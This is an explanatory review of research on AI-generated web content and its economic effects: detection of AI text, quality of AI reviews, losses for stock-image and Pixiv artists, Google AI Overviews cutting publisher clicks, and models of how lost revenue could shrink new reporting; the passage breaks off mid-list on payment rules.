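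Missed AI text is the bigger problem now. In September 2026 the website company Wix overhauled its AI site builder. He and Govindan generated 67 new sites with it, and their method, which had worked on Wix's older output, caught none of them. It also missed every site they made with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's paid detector caught all 660 new Wix posts and wrongly flagged none of 660 old pages, but checking 100,000 sites with it would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for their method. Their count is therefore a minimum. The 24% is probably too low as well, because much of the AI text used to measure detection rates came from 2023 models.

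Graphite used three commercial detectors, which missed 2% or less of the articles it generated with three models that were recent in early 2026. Detectors failing on those models are therefore unlikely to explain the plateau it found. But Graphite tested the detectors only on unedited articles, and AI text is harder to detect after a writer reworks it. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) quotes researchers as saying that a definitive count isn't possible, partly because people increasingly write together with AI.

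These counts don't measure quality either. In Visokay and colleagues' data, a page of opening hours that a plumber tidied up with a chatbot adds to the AI share, while an eHow article that a freelancer rushed out in 2010 does not. The AI share shows how far the new tools have spread, which is at best an indirect guide to published quality.

### What reaches readers

The AI share is consistently lower among pages that are easy to find than among everything published. In a separate study, Graphite found that AI generated 14% of the articles ranking in Google Search and 18% of those that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited. The AI articles in Google Search also tended to rank lower than the others.

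Comparing that 14% with the 50% of new articles exaggerates the effect of ranking, because some of the articles that rank are older than ChatGPT. If half of all ranking articles were that old, AI would account for 28% of the rest, still well below 50%. Graphite is a marketing agency that sells help with search rankings, so it benefits when companies believe that unedited AI text won't rank. It did not measure how many people visited the articles.

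Bing seems to filter less. He and Govindan searched it for 10,000 how-to titles between February and August 2025 and classified the sites in the results. AI-dominated sites made up 13.6% of them, and 44% of searches returned at least one in the top 10. Their median position was 12, only slightly lower than the 11 for other sites. The Internet Archive had captured the web addresses of two-thirds of the AI-dominated sites before 2023. Some of those addresses, including one that once belonged to a non-profit policy centre, had been unused for years before someone filled them with AI text.

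Visokay and colleagues sorted domains by PageRank, which estimates the share of time that someone following links at random would spend on each domain. On the roughly 900 most central domains, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% on the least central ones, such as hair salon and dog-walking sites. The random reader would spend about 30% of their time on the central domains. Weighting pages by that time puts the AI share between 16% and 21%, compared with 24% unweighted. Real readers also spend much of their time on a few big sites, though they don't follow links at random.

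Generative search engines also cite AI-written pages, which made up about 16% of the roughly 19,000 cited pages examined in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026). The AI-written pages came from 1,754 domains, two-thirds of which supplied only one, so the search engines were mostly picking up scattered pages rather than relying on a few large content farms.

| Study | AI share of what people publish | AI share of what is easier to find or sells |
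|---|---|---|
| Graphite | About 50% of new articles | 14% of articles ranking in Google |
| He and Govindan | 25% of sites new in early 2025 | 13.6% of sites in Bing's how-to results |
| Visokay and colleagues | 24% of pages | 11.6% of pages on the most central domains |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | 20% of novels | 12% of early sales |

Readers therefore see AI text less often than counts of new pages suggest, and viewed quality has probably fallen less than published quality. None of the web studies has data on visits, so the size of the difference is uncertain. They provide even less evidence about best quality. The closest evidence comes from books, where the most popular titles were as widely read as before.

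### Which reviews readers find useful

Online reviews offer a more direct measure of quality because other users vote on whether each one helped them. Reviews are free to read, and their writers are usually unpaid. Knight and Bart (2023), in *Generative AI and User-Generated Content*, collected reviews written before and after ChatGPT's release, covering 3,082 San Francisco restaurants on Yelp and photographic equipment on Amazon.

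After the release, reviews that a detector attributed to AI received fewer useful or helpful votes than other reviews, by about 0.15 of a standard deviation on both Yelp and Amazon. Reviews flagged before the release, which were probably false positives, did no worse than the rest on Yelp and slightly better on Amazon. So the later gap doesn't seem to come from a writing style that detectors happen to flag.

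Some of the gap could come from timing, because newer reviews have had less time to collect votes and Knight and Bart don't list a review's date among their controls in this comparison. They also compared the same reviewers before and after the release, which removes this problem. On Yelp, votes still fell for reviewers who used more AI, and the decline came entirely from reviewers without the site's "Elite" badge for trusted reviewers. On Amazon, where they could follow far fewer people, the result wasn't statistically significant.

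The detector's false positives make the true effect hard to measure. It flagged about 1.5% of Yelp reviews as AI-written before ChatGPT existed and 2.5% to 3.5% in 2023, so perhaps half the reviews it flagged in 2023 were written by people. Counting them as AI reviews would make AI reviews look better than they were. AI writing tools have also improved a great deal since 2023, so the quality gap between AI and human reviews today is unknown.

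Reimers and Waldfogel suggest that star ratings help readers choose among the larger number of books. The gain they estimate for readers depends on bad books being easy to ignore. Ignoring them would be harder if AI also made ratings and reviews less reliable.

### The case for slop

*Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI slop is growing because people collectively want more content than humans can supply. It objects that the usual criticism of slop as pollution doesn't explain this growth. Many subjects interest too few people for ads to cover the cost of an article or a video. At $5 of ad revenue per thousand views, a subject with 500 interested readers brings in $2.50, which can't cover a $15 article but easily covers a five-cent one. Those readers could get an article where they previously had none, and even a mediocre one may be worth having.

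Kommers and colleagues also argue that slop can have cultural value. In 1939 the critic Clement Greenberg dismissed popular songs and Norman Rockwell's illustrations as kitsch, but both later won respect. People may use an AI picture of themselves walking on the moon to express something that matters to them, even if it took little effort to make.

The argument about unmet demand is strongest for things that people make for themselves or their friends. Ad-funded publishers choose subjects for their search traffic and ad rates, as Demand Media did, and keep adding pages after the first useful one. He and Govindan traced 18 AI-dominated sites to a single AdSense account. Each covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and together they had published more than 290,000 posts. A few of those posts may answer questions that nobody had answered before, but most probably compete with existing pages.

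The growth of slop is also weak evidence that people want it, since sites earn ad money even from visits people regret. Ad-funded AI sites seem to be built for people who won't return. He and Govindan found subscription or donation links on 3.1% of AI-dominated sites and 8.6% of others.

Junk can also make people distrust a whole medium. Stat Significant's *How Much of the Internet Is AI Slop?* (2026) compares slop to the video games of the early 1980s, when companies as unlikely as Quaker Oats released hastily made titles for Atari's console. The North American console market had collapsed by 1984 and recovered after Nintendo imposed strict quality standards on outside developers. Readers may put up with far more junk than players did, because a bad page takes a few seconds of their time rather than their money. Nintendo could also refuse to license a game for its console. Nobody can keep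 a page off the web in that way, though search engines and platforms can decide whether to show it and whether to pay for it.

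## What happens to people who make costly content

Large numbers of cheap pages take views and sales from people who spend more on each item. This may remove the income that paid for the best articles, even though those articles are as good as before. Cheap pages may also make readers warier, which gives them more reason to choose a familiar name. The best evidence on lost sales comes from markets for pictures, and the best evidence on the value of a trusted name comes from an experiment with a German newspaper.

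### Stock images

Stock-image sites sell businesses, bloggers and journalists pictures of things like a woman filling up a car at a petrol station. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest sites, which they don't name. In December 2022 the site announced that it would accept AI-made images if their makers labelled them, and it began doing so six months later. It excluded pictures of real brands, mainly because of copyright concerns.

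This exclusion created a comparison group. Goldberg and Lam treated each of 1,841 search keywords as a small market. Of these, 395 were for brands such as Starbucks or Tesla. They then measured how much more the open markets changed than the brand markets over the same months. This method, called difference-in-differences, filters out anything that affected the whole site equally. The table shows the results from the seventh month after the announcement onwards, with percentages converted from logarithmic estimates.

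| Change in open markets, relative to brand markets | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images per month | +119% | −20% |
| Artists uploading | +89% | −22% |
| New images sold | +48% | −32% |
| Share of new images sold | −4.8 points | −5.6 points |

Buyers evidently wanted the AI images. But sales of images made without AI fell faster than the number of those images on offer, so an artist who uploaded as much as before would have sold roughly 15% fewer pictures. Artists couldn't respond by changing their prices, because the site charges the same for every image and pays the artist 33%.

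The growth in total sales is less certain than the drop in human artists' sales. Goldberg and Lam could see whether an image had ever sold but not when, so they assumed it sold in the month the artist uploaded it. When they instead spread sales over later months, the growth in total sales shrank to 13%, while the drop in sales of images made without AI stayed at about a third.

Many artists left before the competition arrived. In the six months between the announcement and the start of the policy, the number of artists uploading images made without AI fell by 16%, and their output fell by 14%. Anyone planning an expensive photo shoot has to guess what the pictures will earn over several years, so they may cancel it as soon as they get bad news about future earnings.

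Those who left seem to have been the weaker artists. Goldberg and Lam scored quality with a program trained on earlier sales to predict whether a picture would sell. The average score of new images rose by about 1%, and even images made without AI improved slightly. Variety, measured by how widely each month's pictures differed, rose by about 6%, entirely because of AI images. These gains are small given that the market's output more than doubled.

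Human artists lost more in large markets than in small ones, although Goldberg and Lam warn that niche markets are particularly at risk. Output made without AI fell by 25% in large markets and 13% in small ones, and sales fell by 38% and 23%. But AI images entered small markets faster, and each human-made image there became less likely to sell. Human artists lost somewhat less in markets for pictures of people, which need a signed release from the model. A release is harder to get when an AI-generated face happens to resemble someone.

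Displaced artists may have moved into brand pictures, which would make the open markets look worse by comparison. Goldberg and Lam tried other comparison groups to reduce this problem and got largely the same results.

### Illustrators on Pixiv

Unlike stock photographers, many artists don't work for money. Pixiv, a Japanese site for anime and manga-style art, has more than 100 million registered users, including both professionals and hobbyists. In October 2022 an American company launched the NovelAI image generator, which drew well in this style and cost as little as $10 a month. By November AI accounted for 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of comics, because the generator couldn't keep a character's hair and clothes consistent between panels.

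*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) uses this difference to compare illustrators with comic artists. Established illustrators reduced their uploads by 10.1% relative to comic artists in the six months after the launch. Only about 0.5% of them switched to AI for most of their work. The AI pictures came mostly from newcomers, who each uploaded about 15 posts a month, compared with 1.6 for an established illustrator.

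Audiences shrank more than output did. Pixiv users bookmark pictures they like, and new bookmarks per illustration fell by about 30%. An illustrator who posted 10% less and got 30% fewer bookmarks per picture would collect 37% fewer in all. Bookmarks matter to income because many illustrators sell subscriptions, commissions or books to their viewers. Some viewers may have moved from illustrations to comics, in which case the comparison exaggerates the loss.

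Illustrators with the most at stake cut back most. Those who usually linked to places where viewers could pay them reduced their uploads by 14.3%, compared with 9.4% for the others. The top 1% of uploaders reduced theirs by about 15%, while the less active half increased theirs by 7%. Kim and colleagues suggest that AI may have helped beginners with sketches or details, though they couldn't observe this. They also point out that earlier studies, which followed only featured or curated artists, found declines of 21% to 38%. Those figures probably overstate the decline among artists as a whole, but they may be more accurate for people whose work is expensive to make.

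Most Pixiv posts draw on existing franchises such as Pokémon or Naruto, and bookmarks fell most in the franchises with the most AI pictures relative to their earlier output. Uploads also fell more in those franchises, but that difference could be due to chance. The illustrators who faced the most AI competition adapted by using fewer of the tags that AI posts favoured and by drawing characters from more franchises.

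The data end in March 2023, shortly before Pixiv restricted bulk uploads, so they show how artists reacted to a sudden surge in uploads but not whether they recovered after the restrictions.

### Stopping early

In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) asked 219 professional and student artists to illustrate two passages from novels, with up to 150 minutes for each. Most of them could use an image generator for the second picture, while a control group worked without AI both times. At least five experts rated each picture without knowing how the artist had made it. The artists were using AI, although Reimers and Waldfogel, the economists who studied Amazon's ebooks, describe them as facing competition from it.

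Artists using the generator reached a quality score of 53 out of 100 in 15 minutes, compared with an hour by hand. The generator helped much less after that. By the one-hour mark, another 15 minutes of work with it brought no measurable improvement, while artists working by hand kept improving for about two hours. With or without the generator, artists tended to stop when the last 15 minutes had added little, so they finished an average of 24 minutes sooner with it.

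Average quality rose slightly, but the increase could be due to chance. About 64% of the artists made a better picture with AI and 36% made a worse one. Some would have done worse on a second picture even without AI, but most of those whose quality fell had also spent less time, and the control group didn't show the same pattern.

The artists were competing for prizes of up to 10,000 yuan (about $1,400), which gave them a good reason to keep working. An ad-funded publisher has less reason to, since an extra hour of polishing is worthwhile only if it brings more views. The generator also reduced the advantage of skill. Artists who did well on the first picture tended to do well on the second, but the correlation was 0.43 in the control group and 0.13 among those who used AI. If that holds in the market, customers will have less reason to pay extra for a skilled illustrator.

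### Why established authors kept publishing

Unlike the picture-makers, established authors on Amazon didn't pull back. Reimers and Waldfogel counted all 479,000 ebooks released in eight subcategories between 2008 and 2025, grouped authors by when they had first published, and adjusted for the usual changes in output over an author's career. Authors who had started before 2023 kept up their usual output until the middle of that year, then gradually began to publish more.

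Several differences between the markets could explain this:

- **Readers follow authors.** Somebody who wants the fourth novel in a series can't replace it with a generated one. A blogger who needs a picture of a petrol station can take any that fits.
- **AI books mostly competed with obscure ones.** Readership of the most popular titles held steady, so successful authors had less to lose.
- **Authors got more help from the tools.** Few of the books that established authors published contained AI text, but Reimers and Waldfogel cite an April 2025 survey of 1,229 authors, most of them self-published, in which 45% used AI to assist with their work.
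- **Amazon limits how many books an author may upload in a day.** Pixiv introduced its limits only after the period that Kim and colleagues studied.
- **Text tools arrived more gradually.** NovelAI could produce a finished illustration in 2022, while language models were still learning to sustain long passages. AI-written novels have taken a rising share of sales since 2023, so the pressure on authors may not have peaked.

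The book study is also weaker evidence on this point than the picture studies, because it has no comparison group of authors unaffected by AI. If self-publishing was already growing, authors could have released more books than before but fewer than they would have without AI. Output also does not measure income, since an author who earns less per book might write more books to make up the difference.

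### A contest model

Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, ask whether human creators can survive in the long run. They adapt the Tullock contest, an economic model in which competitors share a prize in proportion to their effort, as if each were buying lottery tickets. The prize here is audience attention, and a creator's effort x counts both the quantity and the quality of the work. If all human creators together produce s, then

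AI's output = α × s^β

a creator's share of attention = x / (s + AI's output)

The first line describes how AI depends on people, since models learn from human work. α (alpha) is how efficiently AI uses that work, and β (beta), between 0 and 1, is how strongly AI's output depends on how much of that work is available.

Suppose ten people compete for $1,000 a month, and each unit of work costs them $1. For simplicity, the total stays at $1,000 however much they produce. If each person chooses the most profitable amount of work, given what the others do, the result is

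| AI's output | Human output | AI output | Income per person | Profit per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 0 | $100 | $10 |
| Equal to human output (α = 1, β = 1) | 450 | 450 | $50 | $5 |
| Three times human output (α = 3, β = 1) | 225 | 675 | $25 | $2.50 |
| 1,000 units regardless (α = 1,000, β = 0) | 0 | 1,000 | $0 | $0 |

In the middle two rows, human work shrinks but never disappears, because AI's output shrinks with it. If everyone stopped, AI would have nothing to learn from, and the next person to produce anything, however little, would get half of the audience if α = 1 or a quarter if α = 3. In the last row, AI needs no human work. The first unit anyone produced would earn at most the $1 it cost, and further units would earn less, so everybody stops.

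Yao and colleagues prove a more general version of the hopeful result. In a large market, a more efficient AI reduces total human output by a limited factor but doesn't eliminate it. They note that some individuals may still do much worse.

Yao and colleagues show that when creators can switch to AI at no cost, there is a stable outcome, under certain conditions, in which those with the highest costs switch and the rest keep making content without it. More switch as AI improves, or as the number of creators grows faster than the audience. In the extreme case, only a few of the most efficient human creators remain. In simulations with 100 creators, total human output and income fell as AI improved, but the average output and income of the remaining human creators rose because so many rivals had switched to AI.

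When creators cover several topics, their choices between AI and manual work may not settle into a stable pattern. In one of the paper's examples, creator A switches to AI, and creator B responds by working less. A's AI then has less to learn from and gets worse, so A goes back to working by hand. That gives B a reason to try AI, and the cycle starts again.

The model probably overstates how much AI's dependence on human creators protects them. Old articles stay online after their authors stop writing, so an AI system can go on using them for years. That matters less for news, because last year's reporting doesn't cover yesterday's council decision. The model also has no way for AI users to pay the people whose work they rely on, so each human creator decides how much to produce without counting its value to the AI, and produces too little from everyone else's point of view.

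"Efficient" is also used narrowly here, to describe a creator who attracts a lot of attention per dollar spent, such as a quick and popular columnist. A reporter who spends three months on a story that few people read is inefficient in this sense, however much the story matters, and would be among the first to give up original work.

The evidence fits parts of the model. On the stock-image site, the weaker artists left, and fewer people made most of the sales of images produced without AI. On Amazon, the less successful authors were more likely to use AI. But Pixiv's most active illustrators cut back more than anyone else, and hardly any established artists there switched to AI. Most of the AI pictures came from new arrivals, whom the version of the model with free switching leaves out.

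### A newspaper's AI quiz

The contest model assigns no value to a creator's name. *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a large and respected German newspaper, tested that value on its readers in February and March 2025. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. One of the four researchers works for the newspaper.

About 17,200 people, nearly all of them subscribers, took a newspaper's quiz that lasted about four minutes. Half, chosen at random, saw three pairs of photographs and had to say which images AI had made. They got only 28% of the answers right. The other half saw similar real photographs and had to name the countries where they were taken, and got 88% right. Because both groups took a quiz, comparing them isolates the effect of learning how hard fakes are to spot.

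The AI quiz made readers more worried about misinformation and slightly less trusting of every news source and platform the researchers asked about, including *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. The estimated fall in trust was 0.1 of a standard deviation in the original paper and 0.05 in the updated results that Campante and colleagues (2026) presented in July.

Yet these readers used the newspaper more. The researchers could follow about 6,000 of them online. In the three days after the quiz, those who had seen the AI images visited the paper's pages 2.5% more often than the others. This effect faded within a couple of weeks, but after five months about 97% of the AI quiz group still subscribed, compared with 96% of the other group. Roughly a third fewer people in the AI quiz group had cancelled, a difference of only about 37 subscribers in this sample.

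Campante and colleagues explain the apparent contradiction with a model in which readers compare sources. AI makes every source less reliable, including the good ones, but a newspaper that checks its pictures loses less reliability than its rivals. Readers can then trust the newspaper less than they used to and still prefer it more strongly to the alternatives.

Readers' trust was worth far more to the newspaper in subscriptions than in page views, which is discouraging for ad-funded publishers. The researchers estimate that keeping more subscribers would bring the newspaper an extra €456,000 a year, along with 3.3 million extra visits. At an RPM (revenue per thousand views) of $5, those visits would earn $16,500 from ads at one page per visit, or $82,500 at five pages per visit.

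A single newspaper's quiz is limited evidence, and the follow-up evidence is thin. In February 2026 the researchers surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people and found no difference in concern or trust. That suggests the change in attitudes doesn't last, but it is little evidence about subscriptions. The same team also ran a larger test in autumn 2025. *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) describes a plan to divide about 150,000 of the newspaper's subscribers into three groups. One would receive an article with a quiz on spotting deepfake videos, another a link to an ordinary story, and the third no email. The registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results. If the retention effect is real, a test of that size should detect it easily.

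### Known names and newcomers

Cheap competition does the most harm to people whose work a buyer can easily replace, such as stock photographers, illustrators of popular characters, and probably writers of ordinary how-to pages. It favours newcomers who use the tools, like those who nearly doubled the number of artists on the stock-image site.

Distrust helps publishers whom readers already know. In the German experiment, the newspaper's heaviest readers visited it more after the AI quiz, while its lightest readers didn't change their habits. A little-known small publisher has mostly light readers. It also can't prove its honesty by looking genuine, since readers who get only 28% of the answers right can't tell genuine from fake. Raptive's survey found that readers trust an article less if they suspect that AI made it, and an honest article can arouse that suspicion too. A careful new recipe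 site may therefore lose readers' trust because of the slop around it. Advertisers who buy space only on lists of known sites add to small publishers' disadvantage.

Small publishers with loyal readers are in a better position, especially if those readers subscribe. This is an inference from a newspaper with a national reputation, since none of these studies tested a local newspaper or a one-person newsletter. Other pressures, such as lost search visits, may outweigh any gain from trust. Brown Brothers Media bought struggling news sites whose familiar names hadn't saved them as businesses, but were still valuable enough for the company to buy the sites and fill them with generated articles.

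Independent creators also depend on their names. EMARKETER forecasts that American creators get most of their income from sponsors, who pay partly for followers' regard for a particular person, which a faceless channel can't easily copy. Creators without a following rely more on payments per view, where they compete directly with accounts that post 30 videos a day. Similarly, self-published authors on Amazon with an established readership mostly kept publishing books without AI text, while new authors who write every word themselves now have to win their first readers in a far more crowded market.

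## When the platform writes the answer itself

A publisher's familiar name earns it ad money only if readers visit its site. Generative tools have made it cheap for a search engine or chatbot to write a new answer for each person who asks a question. A reader who is satisfied with that answer has no need to visit the publisher's site, and without a visit the publisher earns no ad money from that reader. Careful medical sites lose visits this way just as content farms do.

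The careful site is more likely to stop publishing when AI answers take away views. Suppose an article gets 4,000 views and earns $5 per thousand, or $20. If AI answers take away 38% of the views, it earns $12.40. A publisher who paid $15 for the article now loses money on it, while one who paid five cents still makes $12.35.

### Google's summaries and the missing clicks

In March 2024 Google began testing AI Overviews, its generated summaries above the ordinary results, on some American searches. It expanded them to all American users in May and to more than 100 countries by the end of October.

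The most quoted figures on the effect of AI summaries come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, which covers 68,879 searches that 900 American adults made in March 2025. About 18% of the searches produced a summary. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of the searches with a summary and 15% of those without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary in only 1% of the searches that had one.

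However, these two groups contain different kinds of searches. Only 8% of one- or two-word searches produced a summary, compared with 53% of searches with ten words or more. Somebody who types the name of a website wants to visit it and rarely gets a summary, so some of the gap would exist even if Google had never introduced summaries.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, avoided this problem by running an experiment. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans to use a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension deleted AI Overviews as each page loaded and moved the other results up. Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the overview averaged 0.38 clicks on ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for people who didn't. The overviews therefore cut these clicks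 by 38%, so publishers lost visits. Clicks on sponsored links didn't change.

If the remaining 58% of searches also lead to about 0.61 clicks each, the loss is about 16% of all clicks from Google. The experiment covered only desktop computers, and the loss could be larger on phones, where a summary fills more of the screen.

Pew's click rates are much lower than Agarwal and Sen's mainly because the two teams counted differently. Pew counted a click only if the next page a person visited matched a link that appeared when Pew's software repeated the search weeks later. Agarwal and Sen's extension recorded each click as it happened.

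Google says the remaining clicks are of higher quality. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen put the fall in clicks at 39.8%. They report that visitors stayed no longer, and were no less likely to leave immediately, when an overview had appeared. People who no longer saw overviews were also just as satisfied with their searches.

Wikipedia lost traffic too, although AI Overviews cite it often. It carries no ads, but it publishes its daily page views. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses them to compare 52,262 English articles with versions in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. Google hadn't yet introduced AI Overviews in the countries where most readers of those versions live. The English articles lost about 15% of their traffic relative to the others. The declines were largest for articles on culture and much smaller for those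 on science and technology.

That 15% depends on comparing the number of views lost rather than the percentage lost. Average daily views of an English article fell from 1,458 to 1,216, or 17%. By a rough calculation from the paper's averages, views in the other four languages fell from 153 to 133, or 14%. Subtracting the 20 views lost in those languages from the 242 lost in English leaves 222, which is 15% of the original English views. But if people everywhere were reading less by the same proportion, for instance because the later months included summer, the overviews explain a fall of only about 4%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan chose to count visits because publishers' income depends on them. The smaller figure is easier to reconcile with the experiment, since overviews reached only some American searches for the first eight weeks of the period and English Wikipedia has readers all over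 the world.

### Questions that go to a chatbot

A chatbot can send a website few visitors while replacing searches that would have sent it more. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, measured both effects using records of American households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025, when OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT.

People visited at least one outside website after 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and 31.1% of Google queries. Total visits were much closer, at about 41 per 100 ChatGPT sessions and 51 per 100 Google queries, because one session can lead to several visits. Both comparisons are rough, because a session can contain many questions and people also use ChatGPT for tasks, such as drafting a letter, that would never have led to a website.

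Ad-funded sites did especially badly. Their share of ChatGPT's referrals was 27.5 percentage points smaller than their share of Google's, while reference, academic and software sites had a larger share of ChatGPT's. People still click through to use a tool or examine a source in detail, but most ad-funded articles offer only the information the chatbot has just given them.

It is harder to tell how many searches ChatGPT replaces. Shi and colleagues found that households searched more in the first few weeks after they started using ChatGPT, then less. After 20 to 30 weeks, their searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo were down by about 39%. But people choose when to start using a chatbot, and whatever prompted them, such as a new job or project, might have changed how much they searched anyway.

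OpenAI provided a better test in February 2025, when it opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. Shi and colleagues compared 945 households that had been using ChatGPT anonymously with 429 that used Google's Gemini. They found no overall change in conventional searches, but households that already searched little cut their searches by 3.7 a week, or 36%. Those households added only about one ChatGPT session every nine weeks, which is too few to explain the drop unless they also began asking ChatGPT different questions in sessions they would have had anyway.

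Small sites may lose the most. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* describes a study of 2,041 people who started using chatbots in 2022 and 2023. Their searches fell by 21.7%, beginning about 20 weeks after they started. Their traffic to the 500 biggest websites didn't change significantly, but traffic to millions of the smallest sites fell by 41.8%. Their browsers also loaded fewer display ads, the kind that publishers sell, but about as many search ads as before.

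Chatbots have become much more popular since these studies' data ended. Shi and colleagues cite OpenAI's November 2026 report that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's.

### When visits could rise

In *Does AI Displace or Complement Web Traffic?*, Duch-Brown, Peukert and colleagues model a summary that gives people useful information before they click. In their model, the click-through rate and the number of pages each visitor opens both fall, but a site's total visits can still rise if the summaries expose it to enough additional people.

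At 0.38 clicks per search instead of 0.61, people would have to make about 60% more searches to produce the same number of visits. Agarwal and Sen found no change in the number of searches. Their two-week experiment may have been too short to change how often people search, and an individual site can gain if Google cites it in answers to searches where it used to rank on the second page. But for publishers as a group, the experiment points to a loss.

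When Google News closed in Spain in 2014 during a dispute over news aggregators, visits to Spanish publishers fell, which suggests the service had been sending them readers. People have to click an aggregator's headline to get the story, whereas an AI answer often contains what they wanted to know.

Google's head of search, Liz Reid, wrote in August 2025 that total clicks to websites were "relatively stable" and that reports of decline used flawed methods. Some of the best-known examples of decline are weaker evidence than they seem. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and the company cut 21% of its staff. But that period began two years before AI Overviews launched and included changes to Google's ranking.

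### How newspapers responded

Many newspapers tried to keep their articles out of AI systems by changing robots.txt, a file that lists which pages crawlers (programs that collect web pages) may visit. Zhao and Berman (2026), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that about three-quarters of 30 large newspaper sites had blocked at least one AI company's crawler, mostly from mid-2023.

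Blocking seems to have reduced their readership. Over the next six weeks, their traffic fell by about 7% compared with newspapers that hadn't blocked. Three separate sources of traffic data gave similar figures, including one that follows only human visitors, though the estimate from that source was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned newspapers less often if they had blocked, so fewer people thought of visiting them. A 7% fall is surprisingly large for 2023, when chatbots sent publishers hardly any visitors. The effect was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks, and smaller publishers showed no clear loss.

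Zhao and Berman found that as text became cheap to produce, newspapers didn't increase their output of articles any faster, but interactive elements on their pages rose by 68% relative to retail sites, and advertising and tracking components by 50%. A platform's summary can't easily reproduce an interactive chart. Extra advertising raises the income from each remaining visit, though it may also make the page less pleasant to read.

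Before May 2024, direct visits to these newspapers were falling while visits from search held steady. Afterwards, both fell. Google also changed its rankings that August, so the timing alone can't show how much of the later fall came from AI Overviews.

In June 2026 Britain's competition regulator ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI search features. But Google can still write a summary from other sites when a publisher opts out, and Agarwal and Sen point out that opting out then doesn't make the reader any more likely to click.

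### From lost visits to lost reporting

In Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model, λ (lambda) is the share of reading time that goes to an AI system or platform instead of to publishers, who therefore keep only 1 − λ of the revenue they would otherwise have. If all articles are truthful,

new information = [(1 − λ) × value of new information / cost of producing it]^(1/(ε − σ))

where σ is the attention exponent and ε (epsilon) determines how steeply costs rise with output. With the values that Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet use in their charts, the exponent is 1, so losing 10% of the revenue cuts new information by 10% straight away.

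Information goes out of date, so society needs a steady supply to maintain its stock, and the stock now starts to shrink. At first this helps publishers, because scarcer information is worth more relative to what it costs to produce. Output recovers part of the loss and settles about 6% below its old level. A larger loss of revenue can do far more damage, because reporters and researchers build on what others have already found. When the stock shrinks a long way, each new piece of work becomes harder to do relative to what it is worth, and publishers produce even less. Solving the model with the chart values gives these long-run results:

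| Share of reading time diverted (λ) | Stock of information (index) |
|---|---|
| 20% | 100 |
| 40% | 81 |
| 50% | 57 |
| 51% | 0 |

When λ is just above 50%, publishers can no longer replace information as fast as it goes out of date, and the stock eventually falls to zero. Once the stock has fallen below about a quarter of its original level, it keeps shrinking even if λ returns to 20%.

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet chose these values for illustration, so the 50% threshold isn't a forecast. Current losses from AI Overviews are much smaller. According to UCLA Anderson Review, search supplied 36.5% of the New York Times's traffic in April 2025. If such a newspaper lost 16% of its search visits, it would lose about 6% of all its visits. A how-to site that gets nearly all its readers from search would lose close to 16% of its visits. The model also leaves out subscriptions, which give newspapers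 income that doesn't depend on each visit.

In this account, more accurate AI makes collapse more likely. People who know that a chatbot makes mistakes still check its sources, which brings publishers some revenue. They would have less reason to check a system that was nearly always right. Better AI could make research cheaper, but it also spreads each discovery faster, reducing the advantage of finding something first. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet can't say which of these effects would be stronger.

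AI companies need fresh information, but competition may weaken their incentive to support the sources that produce it. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet suggest that a monopolist would have some reason to support its sources, because it would suffer from a shortage of information later. A company with many rivals would bear the whole cost of sending readers to those sources, while its rivals could also use the resulting articles.

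*AI and the Collapse of the www* (Chan, 2026) studies a platform that doesn't fully account for how today's answers affect tomorrow's supply of content. Such a platform sends too few visits back to publishers, and expensive sources can become "subcritical", the physics term for a chain reaction that dies out.

In a hypothetical case, a publisher spends all its ad revenue on new articles. An investigation that costs $500 and draws 120,000 views at $5 per 1,000 views earns $600, enough to fund 1.2 more investigations. If AI answers take 38% of the views, it earns $372, enough for 0.74. A hundred investigations would then fund 74, those would fund 55, and the number would keep falling. An article that costs five cents and draws 1,000 views would still earn $3.10 after the same loss, enough to fund 62 more.

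Chan's result holds even if articles are true, AI answers are accurate and readers are rational. The effect can also reinforce itself, because visits help search engines judge which sources are good. When people stop visiting, ordinary search gets worse and more of them turn to AI answers. Chan's proposed remedies include royalties to replace the value of lost visitors, and special payments for sources on the most important topics.

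### Paying for facts instead of visits

A royalty that replaced only the lost ad revenue would be small per answer. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, publishers lost 0.23 clicks per AI Overview. At an RPM of $5 and one page per visit, that is about a tenth of a cent in lost revenue per answer, or $1.15 per thousand. The platform would still need a way to divide the money, since one answer may combine facts that dozens of sites have published.

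*Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to pay publishers when AI systems use their information. A language model breaks every article into "lego blocks", each a single fact or piece of commentary, and an index records which publishers carried each block and when. When an AI system writes an answer, it cites the blocks it used, and the index determines which publishers get paid. Several of the researchers work at Microsoft, which in February 2026 announced a marketplace for paying publishers.

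They compare three payment rules:

- **Equal split.** Everyone who carried a block gets the same share of its value.
- **First publication.** The publisher that carried a block first gets all of its value.
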